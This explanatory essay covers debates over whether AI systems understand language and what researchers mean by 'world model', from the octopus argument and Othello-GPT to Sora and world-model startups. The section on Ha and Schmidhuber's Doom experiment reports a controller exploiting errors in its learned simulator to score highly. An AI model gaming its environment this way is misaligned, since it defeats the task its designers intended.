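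Systems have since passed all of these thresholds. Stanford released a second version of its reading test, with more than 50,000 questions that the accompanying paragraph doesn't answer, and in March 2019 a system beat the human scores on that one too, on both measures. Sam Bowman, a linguist at New York University who wanted evidence of real comprehension, published a nine-task test in 2018. The next year, Quanta Magazine ran the headline *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* Tests like these have long been too easy for the latest models, and companies now announce results on professional exams instead, such as GPT-4's on the bar exam.

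### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make an argument about understanding that does not depend on test scores. They distinguish the form of language, the marks and sounds that anyone can observe, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between a form and what the speaker intends by it. The intention concerns something outside language, such as getting a window opened, and to understand is to recover that intention from the form. Because a language model trains on form alone, they conclude that it has no way to learn the relation, however much text it gets.

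"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) presents a thought experiment in which two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns. After a long time it cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, a reply such as "great job!" is enough. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

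Bender and Koller's bear example was also a prediction about what language models would be unable to do, and that prediction has held up badly. They tried a similar plea for help on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and got useless replies. Current chatbots give sensible advice. A defender of the example can answer that the advice comes from people who wrote about bears, and the model only passes it on. That may be so, but then we can no longer judge from the islander's death whether the octopus understood her.

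A second reply is that the octopus has too little data. It overhears only two people, whereas a language model trains on a large part of what people have written, including descriptions of bears and instructions for making weapons. Patterns in that text come partly from patterns in the world, so a network may need some internal representation of the world to predict the text well. Several research groups have looked for such representations inside networks.

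The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen have questioned whether direct contact matters as much as the octopus story suggests. Most people who talk about Aristotle know him only through words, but they can refer to him because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to people who met him. Perhaps a model's words get their reference in the same way. Bender and Koller could respond that people have some experience of the world and mean something when they speak, but whether reference requires this is the point in dispute.

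Current systems don't train on form alone, and for them this is the most important reply to Bender and Koller, who restricted their claim to training on form. Developers also use images, people's ratings of answers, and the results of running the programs that a model writes. Evidence about what a program does when it runs goes beyond form, so the argument does not apply, as stated, to the leading models of 2026. It still has some force against anyone who infers from fluent text alone that a system knows what the text is about, which is roughly what the newspapers did in 2018.

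### What researchers meant by the word

By 2022 the disagreement had spread well beyond linguistics. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) asked whether such models understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, "in any humanlike sense". They cite a poll that year of 480 language researchers, who split almost evenly (51% to 49%) on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Since all of these researchers could look up the same test results, much of the split must come from what they took "understand" to require.

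One side holds that a system understands language if it handles enough varied uses of it. The other side requires the kind of concepts that Mitchell and Krakauer associate with people, which work as internal models of cause and effect and let someone cope with a new situation after very little experience. Mitchell and Krakauer do not choose a definition, but suggest that there are several modes of understanding and that a machine's could differ from a human's.

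### Explaining a concept and using it

If machines can understand in a different way, tests designed for people may mislead. Schools test with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of familiar ways. A student who can explain what a haiku is, for example, can usually recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) call such test questions "keystones". They worry that a model might answer the keystones correctly and then misuse the concept in ways no person would. Its right answers would then be a façade, like the villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great.

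"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to recognise, write or edit examples of them. The models gave correct definitions more than 90% of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, they failed about four in ten of the writing and editing tasks. One model correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't.

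Many students can also recite a definition without being able to apply it, so the contrast with people may be weaker than the idea of a keystone assumes. A language model receives tokens rather than sounds, so a failure to rhyme may reflect its input more than its grasp of the concept. The results also describe models available by early 2025, and there is no good reason to expect the same failure rates from the much stronger models of 2026. But anyone can repeat the test on a new model by asking for a definition and then for twenty examples.

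### Which claims a test can settle

*Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes that an agent, human or machine, understands a subject if it does well on average over a stated set of questions and avoids ridiculous answers, regardless of what goes on inside it. Testers can't ask every question, so they have to sample. If a system gives a ridiculous answer with probability p, the chance that it gives none on n random questions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. Three hundred answers with no ridiculous ones therefore support, with 95% confidence, a rate below 1%. A hospital that wanted a rate below one in 10,000 would need about 30,000 such answers.

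The paper suggests that explanations could reduce this burden, because a correct explanation of one answer implies that the test-taker can answer many similar questions. That inference failed for the models Mancoridis and colleagues tested, so testers should check it for each new model before relying on it.

Most of what companies say about understanding can be tested once the missing details are specified. For a claim that a system reads "as well as a person", these are the kind of text, the group of people and the scoring rule. Microsoft's claim was true when its system was compared with hurried workers on Wikipedia paragraphs and scored by exact match. It was false for product reviews and careful readers, and even much better systems still fell short of that standard in 2019. Testing a claim that a video model understands physics requires a list of events whose outcome the model should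 get right.

The octopus argument is only partly testable. Its prediction that a system trained on text would fail to help the islander could be refuted. If its defenders now hold that even perfect advice would not count as understanding, because the system intends nothing by it, then no test score will change their minds, and people who use "understand" to mean reliable performance will have no question left to settle. Some philosophers would deny that this disagreement is only about a word, since they think there is a fact about whether a system has intentions. Nobody has yet proposed a test for that fact that both sides accept.

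## What "world model" means in research

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) argue that asking whether a network "understands" its input mostly leads to misunderstandings. They suggest asking whether it builds a world model, because experiments can settle that question. But "world model" has several meanings. Researchers use the term for a program that predicts the effects of an action, one that generates plausible video, one that predicts an abstract summary of what comes next, and a pattern inside a network from which somebody can read a fact about the outside world. Each definition is reasonable, but a system can meet one and fail the others.

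### Craik's small-scale models

The idea of a world model is older than computer science. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking works by imitating reality. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will bear a train translates the bridge into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into a prediction about the bridge. Craik pointed out that machines already did something similar. Kelvin's tide predictor used pulleys on levers to add oscillations of different frequencies, so that their sum rose and fell as the tide did at a given place.

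Craik defined a model as a physical or chemical system with "a similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. He wrote that a model need not look like its object. The pulleys in a tide-predicting machine, for example, look nothing like the sea. He also expected every model to break down somewhere, since it is a different thing from what it imitates.

Craik's best-known sentence describes an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of external reality "and of its own possible actions" in its head, which lets it try out alternatives and choose the best before it moves. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* quotes the sentence but replaces the words about actions with an ellipsis. The omitted words matter because an organism that models only how the world usually goes cannot compare two things it might do.

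Early AI researchers wrote such models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, answered questions like "Can a pyramid support a block?" using its programmer's description of a miniature world of blocks. Hand-written models did not work in realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, declaring that "the world is its own best model". A robot that looks at the room has more current information than one that relies on a description, but looking shows only the present, not what would follow from an action the robot hasn't taken.

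### Models that learn

In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* described a way for a program to learn its own model. The program has two neural networks. A controller chooses actions, and a model network predicts the next sensor readings from the current ones and the controller's action. These readings include special "pain" and "pleasure" inputs that indicate how well the program is doing. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and actual readings. The program can then work backwards through the model network to find how a slightly different action would have changed the predicted pain, and adjust the controller accordingly.

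The experiments were small. In one, a cart had to keep a pole upright without information about speeds, and the best results came when exact equations for the cart and pole replaced the learned model. Schmidhuber also described a failure he called deadlock, in which a controller can settle on one action and repeat it, so the model never learns what other actions do. The model's predictions can then be perfect for every action taken and still be useless for choosing a better one. His remedies were to add randomness to the controller's choices and to reward it for reaching situations that the model predicts badly.

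Researchers were using the phrase "world model" for learned models by 1990. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990) describes a model learned by interacting with an unknown environment. One network proposed a plan, and the program then improved the plan by passing it through a chain of copies of the world model.

### The definition in reinforcement learning

This tradition belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by taking actions and collecting rewards. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWorldLib*, write the standard definition as three probability distributions:

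- state transition: p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)
- observation: p(oₜ | sₜ)
- reward: p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here p(x | y) means the probability of x given y, and t counts time steps. The state sₜ is a full description of the environment at step t, and aₜ is the action taken at that step. The observation oₜ is what a camera or sensor shows of the state, and rₜ is the reward. The core of the definition is the transition model, which makes an action-conditioned prediction, meaning it predicts what happens next if a particular action is taken.

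An observation can leave out much of the state. A photograph of a ball in mid-air does not show whether the ball is rising or falling, although the state includes its speed and direction. A program that sees only photographs must therefore estimate the state from everything it has seen and done so far. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), calls the result a latent state. In practice this is a list of numbers that summarises the past well enough to predict the future.

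To use such a model, a planning program starts from its estimate of the present state, applies the transition model repeatedly under one sequence of actions, and adds up the predicted rewards. It repeats this for other sequences and picks the best. This procedure does not require a picture. MuZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind, reached superhuman play in several games without being given their rules. According to Zidan and colleagues, its learned model predicts only the quantities that matter for planning.

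### Car racing and Doom

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) popularized the term in its current form. The paper's agent has three parts. V, for vision, compresses each video frame into a short list of numbers, z. M, for memory, predicts the next list by computing p(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ), where aₜ is the agent's action and hₜ is M's running summary of the past. C, the controller, picks an action from a weighted sum of z and h. In the first experiment, V and M together had nearly 4.8 million adjustable values, and C had 867.

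That experiment used a car-racing game with randomly generated tracks. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of random driving and trained V and M on them, without the score. They then tuned C with an evolutionary method, which tries many variants and favours those that score well. The agent averaged 906 points over 100 tracks. The best earlier result was 838, and 900 counted as solving the task. When C received only z, without M's summary, the car wobbled, missed sharp corners and averaged 632.

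The car-racing result does not show that the agent planned inside its world model, though. The controller learned and drove in the real game, with M's summary as an extra input. In a second experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber tested whether the model could replace the game, using the shooting game Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs from monsters across a room, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They had M predict whether the player would die in the next frame, and trained the controller entirely in the simulation M produced.

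In early attempts, the controller learned to exploit errors in the simulation by moving in ways that stopped the monsters from firing or made a fireball vanish as it formed. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons. M was only approximately right, and it was most likely to be wrong in situations far from its training data, which optimisation will lead the controller into if they score well. The controller could also read M's internal memory, which a player of the real game never sees.

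To fix this, they made the simulation more random. A setting called temperature controls how widely M's predictions vary when the program draws the next z. The table gives average scores from the simulated game, then from 100 runs of the real one.

| Temperature | Simulated game | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
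| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play survives about 210 steps in the real game, so the two controllers with almost perfect simulated scores did no better than chance. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller beat the best earlier score, 820, without training in the real game. This was a remarkable result, but the real scores varied widely from run to run, and nobody could have known that 1.15 was the right temperature without trying the controllers in the real game.

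*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Ha and Schmidhuber with the first success of this kind at scale from raw pixels, and notes that the idea was by then twenty-eight years old and only the tools were new. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the Doom episode and concludes that an agent trained in a world model optimises against the quirks of a neural network. This risk applies to any learned simulator, so a high score in one is weak evidence that the agent will perform well elsewhere.

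The 2018 paper has some features of hype. Ha and Schmidhuber call the simulation a "hallucinated dream", and they write that M learns to simulate the game's logic, its physics and the behaviour of the enemies, although it could not keep track of how many monsters were in the room. But they also give the formula, admit the problem with the monsters and devote a section to how the agent cheated, so someone who reads the whole paper is unlikely to be misled. Many more people saw the title, which suggests models of worlds, than read the paper, as also happened with the chain-of-thought paper.

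### Predicting video, and predicting something simpler

From about 2022 the term spread to systems that generate video. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, trace this change and count six things now called world models. In the narrow sense, a world model predicts the results of actions, while in the broad sense it is anything that predicts or generates future states of the world, in pixels or any other form.

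They attribute the shift mostly to the available data. Video is plentiful, but recordings of several actions tried from the same starting point are rare. Video generators also improved so much that predicting the next frames began to look like a way to model the world. Once developers let users steer such a generator, it could be mistaken for a simulator.

The two readings differ in how they treat actions. A video predictor estimates p(future frames | history). A planner needs p(future frames | history, do(actions)), where "do" means that someone sets the actions from outside, regardless of what would normally have happened. Someone who has watched many drivers can predict that the car ahead will brake at a red light, but ordinary traffic contains little evidence about what the car would do if the driver pressed the accelerator instead.

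Zeng and colleagues do not count text-to-video generators as world models, because a system that receives only a written prompt does not perceive or interact with an environment. Several of them work on Kling, the video generator of the Chinese company Kuaishou, so they had some incentive to use a broader definition. Their definition also requires long-term memory and an understanding of the physical world, which goes well beyond the three formulas. A perfect model of chess, for example, satisfies the formulas without representing anything physical.

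In *WorldFoundry* (November 2026), Tian, Hou and colleagues require a generative world model to have a persistent internal state. An action must change that state in a way that constrains what the model generates later, and new observations must revise it. If a user knocks over a chair in a generated room, looks away and looks back, the chair should still be on the floor. They regard a convincing picture as neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of such a state.

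In 2022 Yann LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that a world model should predict an abstract representation of the next observation rather than its pixels. If a car's camera films a street lined with trees, a program that must predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on the movement of leaves, which is unpredictable and doesn't matter to the driver. In LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, an encoder E turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor learns to predict E(oₜ₊₁) from E(oₜ) and, in some versions, the action. The encoder can leave out the leaves. Training needs a safeguard, because an encoder that gave the same list for every image would make prediction trivially perfect.

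*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, agrees that exact pixels are the wrong goal but argues that reconstructing the image is a good way to find out what an encoder has discarded. An encoder might discard a pedestrian half hidden behind a tree along with the leaves, and a developer who looks only at its numerical output could miss the error. The paper also distinguishes researchers who want a model chiefly to understand the present situation, and treat prediction as a training signal, from those who want the forecasts themselves. The dispute about pixels is partly about these purposes, since someone who wants to make films has no reason to follow LeCun in avoiding pixel prediction.

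### Othello-GPT

In another branch of research, researchers train a network only to predict sequences, then look inside it for a world model, meaning a representation of whatever produced the sequences. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc, which then changes colour. The colour of the disc on a square therefore depends on the whole course of the game.

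Li and colleagues trained a small GPT language model, which they called Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received only lists of squares, such as "E3, D3", with no board, colours or rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. When they tested this copy on games that did begin with that move, its error rate was 0.02%.

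They then trained probes, which are simple functions that read a fact from a network's internal activity, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes weighted sums of the activity, and it got more than 20% of squares wrong. A slightly more complex kind got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. On an untrained network, that kind got about 26% wrong, which means that training had put the information there.

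A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the network's activity until the probe's output for one square switched to a different colour, then checking whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. They found an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. Had the predictions stayed the same, the average would have been 2.68. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, where the average was 0.06. This is hard to explain if the network had only stored common sequences of moves.

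Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why earlier linear probes had failed. The network records pieces as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white, and this is all it needs to find legal moves. Working out "black" from "mine" also requires knowing whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot combine the two facts because it only computes a weighted sum. A linear probe trained on "mine" and "yours" labels was right on 99.6% of squares.

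They also found that in the second half of the game the network often computes the legal moves before it has computed the full board, perhaps because most of the remaining empty squares are legal anyway. Altering the board representation still changed the predicted moves in late positions, with about 0.11 errors per position, so the network seems to have both a board and some shortcuts. Quanta Magazine describes what researchers find in such networks as "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that do not together represent a board, which is too strong for Othello. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples.

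Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, and even there the model needed a lot of data. The copy that Li and colleagues trained on about 110,000 championship games made illegal predictions 5% of the time, and probes recovered the board state from it much less accurately than from the copy trained on more games. The experiments refute the claim that a network trained on sequences can *only* learn surface patterns. They don't show how far a chatbot represents the messier world that people write about.

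### What must factor through what

Three members of the Othello team later turned this kind of finding into a general definition, the one in the 2025 paper by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. W is the world, here a real living room. An observation function α turns W into the data X that the network receives, here camera images. The first part of the network, f₁, turns X into internal activity Z, and the second part, f₂, turns Z into the output Y, commands to the motors. M is a simplified description of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan, and φ is the rule by which a person looking at the room would fill it in. The network contains the world model M if there is a probe g for which

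φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The small circle means "apply the function on the right first". A position in the room can be mapped to the floor plan in two ways. Someone can look at the room and mark the position, or the camera can film the room, the network can partly process the image, and the probe can read the position from the network's internal activity. The definition requires both routes to give the same position, at least approximately. Mathematically, φ must factor through the network's internal activity.

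As it stands this is too easy to satisfy. If g could be any function at all, it could do all the work itself, and almost any network that had not destroyed the image would contain a model of almost anything visible in it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require φ and g to come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear ones for g. They add further conditions:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read M directly from the input X. In Othello, a square is occupied if it appears in the list of moves, so a probe that detects occupied squares reveals nothing about the network. The colours do require computation.
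- The model is *emergent* if no simple function can read M from the output Y. A network trained to report positions will obviously contain positions.
- The model is *causal* if M determines some aspect of the output. In 2017 researchers found one neuron in a network trained on Amazon reviews that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When they fixed its value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews accordingly.

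The definition doesn't depend on how well the network performs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it unhelpful to say that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it plays perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table. Their definition also omits actions, which they leave for future work. They note in a footnote that the systems Ha and Schmidhuber called world models do not necessarily contain one in this sense.

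The weak point of the 2025 definition is the word "simple". In 2022 a linear probe for black and white failed on Othello-GPT, and in 2023 a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" succeeded on the same network. Under the definition, the first result counts against a world model and the second counts for one. A failed search may only mean that the researchers looked for different features from the ones the network represents, so a positive finding is much more informative than a negative one.

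### A robot in a corridor

A small example shows how the senses differ. A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, each with a different poster. Engineers repeatedly film a robot walking right from cell 1 to cell 5, never stepping left, and train several systems on the recordings. Someone then wants to know where the robot will be if it starts in cell 3, turns to face left and takes one step. The right answer is cell 2.

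**A frame predictor** takes the video so far and produces the next frame. It will show the poster in cell 4, sharp and correctly lit. That is the right forecast for the robot in the recordings, but the system has no action input, so it can't predict what the robot would see if it acted differently.

**An action-conditioned model** does have such an input, so it will produce an answer. Let a be the action (+1 for a step right, −1 for a step left), s the current cell and s′ the next. The rules s′ = s + 1, which ignores the action, and s′ = s + a both fit every recording perfectly. For a step left from cell 3, the first rule gives cell 4 and the second gives cell 2, and nothing in the data favours either. If the model gets it right, that is because someone built in the assumption that left is the reverse of right. Even the second rule wrongly puts a robot that steps left from cell 1 in cell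 0, because the recordings never show it meeting that wall.

**A network with a readable position** might be the frame predictor itself, if a probe can recover the number 3 from its activity. The probe gives the current position. If an engineer changed the internal 3 to a 2, the network would predict the poster from cell 3, because it still predicts a step right. Someone who knows that left means one cell lower can use the readout to work out where a step left would lead, but that knowledge comes from the person, not the network. The position may not even count as learned, since with five fixed posters a linear probe could read it from the raw images.

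**A lookup table** built from the recordings has four rows, one for each step from cell 1 to cell 5. It has no row for a step left from cell 3, so it returns nothing for that step. This is arguably the best response of the four, because the gap is visible. A complete table, with a row for each action in each of the five cells, would answer all ten questions correctly. It would be a perfect world model in the reinforcement-learning sense, but it would contain no internal representation of the kind that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define.

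Schmidhuber's deadlock is the same problem, with a controller in place of the engineers. According to Yu and colleagues, a model can learn the effects of actions from recordings only if the data cover those actions and nothing hidden influences both the choice of action and what follows. Suppose the engineers record some steps to the left, but the operator only steps left on hearing a trolley approach. A model trained on these recordings will predict that stepping left makes a trolley come. Video of people, which developers increasingly use to train robots, is worse still, because nobody recorded the actions and another program has to guess them.

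In one direction the senses do imply each other. An accurate action-conditioned model also gives ordinary forecasts, provided one knows how the robot tends to behave:

p(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the robot takes action a in cell s, and the sum runs over all the actions. Adding an observation model turns the forecasts into video. The model can't be recovered from the forecasts, however. In the corridor recordings, π is 1 for a step right and 0 for a step left, so the model's prediction for a step left is multiplied by 0 and could have any value without affecting the forecast.

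Most of the other implications also fail. The complete table shows that a system can predict the effects of actions correctly without an internal representation. The frame predictor shows that a position can be readable from a model that cannot predict the effects of actions. A model that predicts in LeCun's abstract space may be excellent for planning but unable to draw a frame. Like any other model, it also needs recordings of steps to the left to learn their effects.

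Othello-GPT comes close to combining the internal and reinforcement-learning senses, because its input is a list of actions. After any legal move, a probe can read the new board from the model's activations. The model could learn to track the board because its 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, and so included the consequences of good, bad and pointless moves. Ha and Schmidhuber also began with random play, and their controller found errors in the simulation in situations that play had not covered.

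## How "world model" became a product category

In February 2024 OpenAI introduced Sora, which turns a written prompt into a video up to a minute long, and brought the idea of a learned simulation of the world to a mass audience. OpenAI described Sora in a technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024). The report cites Ha and Schmidhuber's paper among many earlier attempts to generate video, but OpenAI wrote of "simulators", not yet of "world models". By the summer of 2026 investors were funding "world model" companies whose products ranged from video games to weather forecasts and computer chips.

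### Sora's clips and OpenAI's claims

To train Sora, OpenAI compressed videos into a smaller numerical form and cut the result into patches, each covering a small part of the picture for a short time. Patches play the same role as tokens in a language model. OpenAI then added random noise to the patches and trained the network to predict the clean originals, given a written description of the video. To make a new video, the network starts from a grid of pure noise and cleans it up to fit the prompt, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

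OpenAI judged the results by eye, publishing sample clips without scores and leaving out the details of the model. In some striking clips, people and objects kept their places in three dimensions as the camera moved, and were often still there after passing behind something or leaving the frame. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man who bit into a burger left bite marks. OpenAI had not written rules about space or objects into the network, and attributed these abilities purely to the scale of the training.

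OpenAI also listed failures: glass did not shatter properly, objects appeared from nowhere, and eating did not always change the food. It had therefore listed eating as both an ability and a failure, but it gave no figure for how often the burger kept its bite marks, so readers could not tell which result was typical. OpenAI (2024) said on the launch page that the clips were unmodified, but it could still have chosen which ones to show.

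One demonstration looked closer to a world model in the reinforcement-learning sense. Given a prompt that mentioned Minecraft, Sora rendered the game's world and also controlled the player. But Sora chose the player's moves itself, so a user could not see what a different move would have led to, as with the frame predictor in the corridor.

Some of OpenAI's claims about Sora went beyond what its clips could show. The clips support the statement that Sora could simulate "some aspects" of people, animals and environments. The forecast that larger video models were "a promising path" to general-purpose simulators of the physical world was a guess, and OpenAI worded it as one. On the launch page, OpenAI presented Sora as groundwork for later systems that would "understand and simulate the real world", which it expected to be a milestone on the way to AGI. No clip could establish that a model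 understands the world. The title of OpenAI's technical report, "Video generation models as world simulators", has no hedge.

### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, answered within about a week. According to Landymore, in *OpenAI's Video-Generating AI Is "Doomed to Failure," Says Meta's Top AI Scientist*, he wrote that "modeling the world for action by generating pixels" was wasteful and doomed. He had argued two years earlier for predicting something simpler than pixels, and now he also explained why generation works for text. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited. There are far more possible images. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

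Sora avoids part of this difficulty because it learns to turn noise into one plausible video without having to list the alternatives. LeCun's objection is stronger as a point about waste, since a planner does not need most of what Sora generates. In a post that the headset maker Vive quoted on its blog, he also wrote that realistic video from a prompt "does not" indicate that a system understands the physical world. The evidence OpenAI had published did not show that Sora had such an understanding.

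Landymore's headline overstated LeCun's claim, implying that he expected the video generator itself to fail. LeCun had condemned pixel generation as a route to planning, and in a follow-up he wrote that there was "nothing wrong with that if your purpose is to actually generate videos".

LeCun also had a rival product, V-JEPA, a model built on his design that Meta had unveiled at almost the same time as Sora. According to The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end*, V-JEPA learns by filling in hidden parts of videos in an abstract form, and LeCun presented it as a step towards a world model. Meta's headline figure was an improvement of between 1.5 and 6 times in training and sample efficiency, which concerns the resources needed for training. Filling in the hidden parts of a video involves no actions either, so in February 2024 neither company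 had shown the public a system that could compare the results of two possible actions.

### What became of Sora

OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025. *Sora 2 is here* (2025) called the original Sora "the GPT-1 moment for video" and described world simulation as critical for training AI that would "deeply understand the physical world". The product, though, was a social app in which people inserted themselves into short videos. Bill Peebles, one of the researchers who wrote the 2024 report, said on the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* podcast that he expected copies of users to live inside Sora, do tasks there and report back, but he gave no date.

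The Sora app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. By January 2026 downloads had fallen 45%, and in March OpenAI announced that it would close the app, as Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported. Sora used a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but that deal ended too, before any money changed hands. The app closed on 26 April, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the API. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that OpenAI may bring Sora back.

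OpenAI closed Sora over cost and kept its researchers on "world simulation research" for robots, so the closure is poor evidence against the simulator claim. The change in its robotics work is more informative. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that OpenAI's researchers began the year assuming the best approach to robotics was to build on models like Sora. They then found that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly, and in November the company moved its robotics staff into other teams. OpenAI also had a financial motive, since it reportedly lost $10.9 billion from operations in its latest quarter and was trying to cut side projects. But Shao also reports that outside researchers who connected Astra to robots found it surprisingly good at some tasks.

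OpenAI stopped relying on the approach it had called promising in 2024 and turned to another that LeCun had also dismissed. In May, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that systems which manipulate language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". By November, this understated what such systems could do.

### From simulators to a market

Google DeepMind published Genie in the same month as Sora. Genie was trained on videos of simple platform games, with no record of which buttons the players had pressed. The system inferred a small set of actions that would explain the changes from one frame to the next, and a user could then choose among them. Genie 3, which followed in August 2025, generates a scene in real time as the user moves through it. Interactive systems like Genie fit the reinforcement-learning sense of "world model" better than Sora does, because the user's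 actions affect the next frame. In January 2025 the chip company Nvidia introduced Cosmos, a family of "world foundation models" that generate video for developers of robots and self-driving cars.

Smaller companies have used the term for more modest products. The Associated Press' *'Godmother of AI' and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026) describes Overworld, a tiny company in Rhode Island that builds video game scenes which respond to a character moving through them. Its founder, Louis Castricato, says no other world model lets you "just walk through doors". Steve Jang's venture firm, Kindred Ventures, has invested in Overworld, a weather forecasting company and a designer of chips suited to world models. Jang expects many types of model to coexist. The term "physical AI" often accompanies "world model". Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie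 Mellon University, who has worked on robots for more than four decades, described physical AI as more or less the evolution of "what we used to call robotics".

Two companies with famous founders raised the largest sums. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The company was less than three months old. The investors valued it at $3.5 billion before adding their own money, so they received a little under a quarter of the company. SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun's new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026) incorrectly gives $3.5 billion as the value after the deal, which was about $4.5 billion.

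Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped make modern image recognition possible, founded World Labs in 2024. The company raised roughly $1 billion. *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li's physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the chipmaker agreed to the purchase on 28 September 2026, entirely in AMD shares. Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) confirmed the deal's completion in mid-November. Kwon (2026), a Korean news report citing AMD's filing with the US securities regulator, says the deal closed on 13 November and AMD issued 14,978,322 shares to World Labs' owners, which is about $547 a share at the announced price.

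### Two sellers define the term

World Labs and Odyssey, a startup that sells an interactive video model, both published classifications of world models in 2026. Both companies began by complaining that people use the term for too many things.

Odyssey published its definition in February. In *On the Origin of Species (of World Models)*, Hawke (2026) reserves the term for models that learn how the world *evolves*, predicting change given an action. He cites DeepMind's Genie and Odyssey as good public examples. He puts World Labs in a separate class, spatial intelligence, whose models learn how the world *appears*, do not predict change and take no actions as input. Hawke writes that the route from these models to more general AI "is not clear", whereas true world models offer the "straightest path" to general multimodal systems. Links to Odyssey's app and paid service follow the essay.

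In *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (June 2026), Li and her team at World Labs sort systems by which part of reinforcement learning's loop they output. A renderer outputs observations, as pixels for people to look at, a simulator outputs states, and a planner outputs actions. Under this scheme, Genie 3 is a renderer, so its pictures "cannot be trusted to design a building or train a robot". Li's team calls the simulator the "linchpin" from which the other two can follow, and World Labs describes its own product, Marble, as its first move into simulation.

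| System | Hawke's class | World Labs' class |
|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | World model | Renderer |
| Odyssey's models | World model | Not mentioned |
| World Labs' Marble | Spatial intelligence (the company as a whole) | Simulator, with some rendering |
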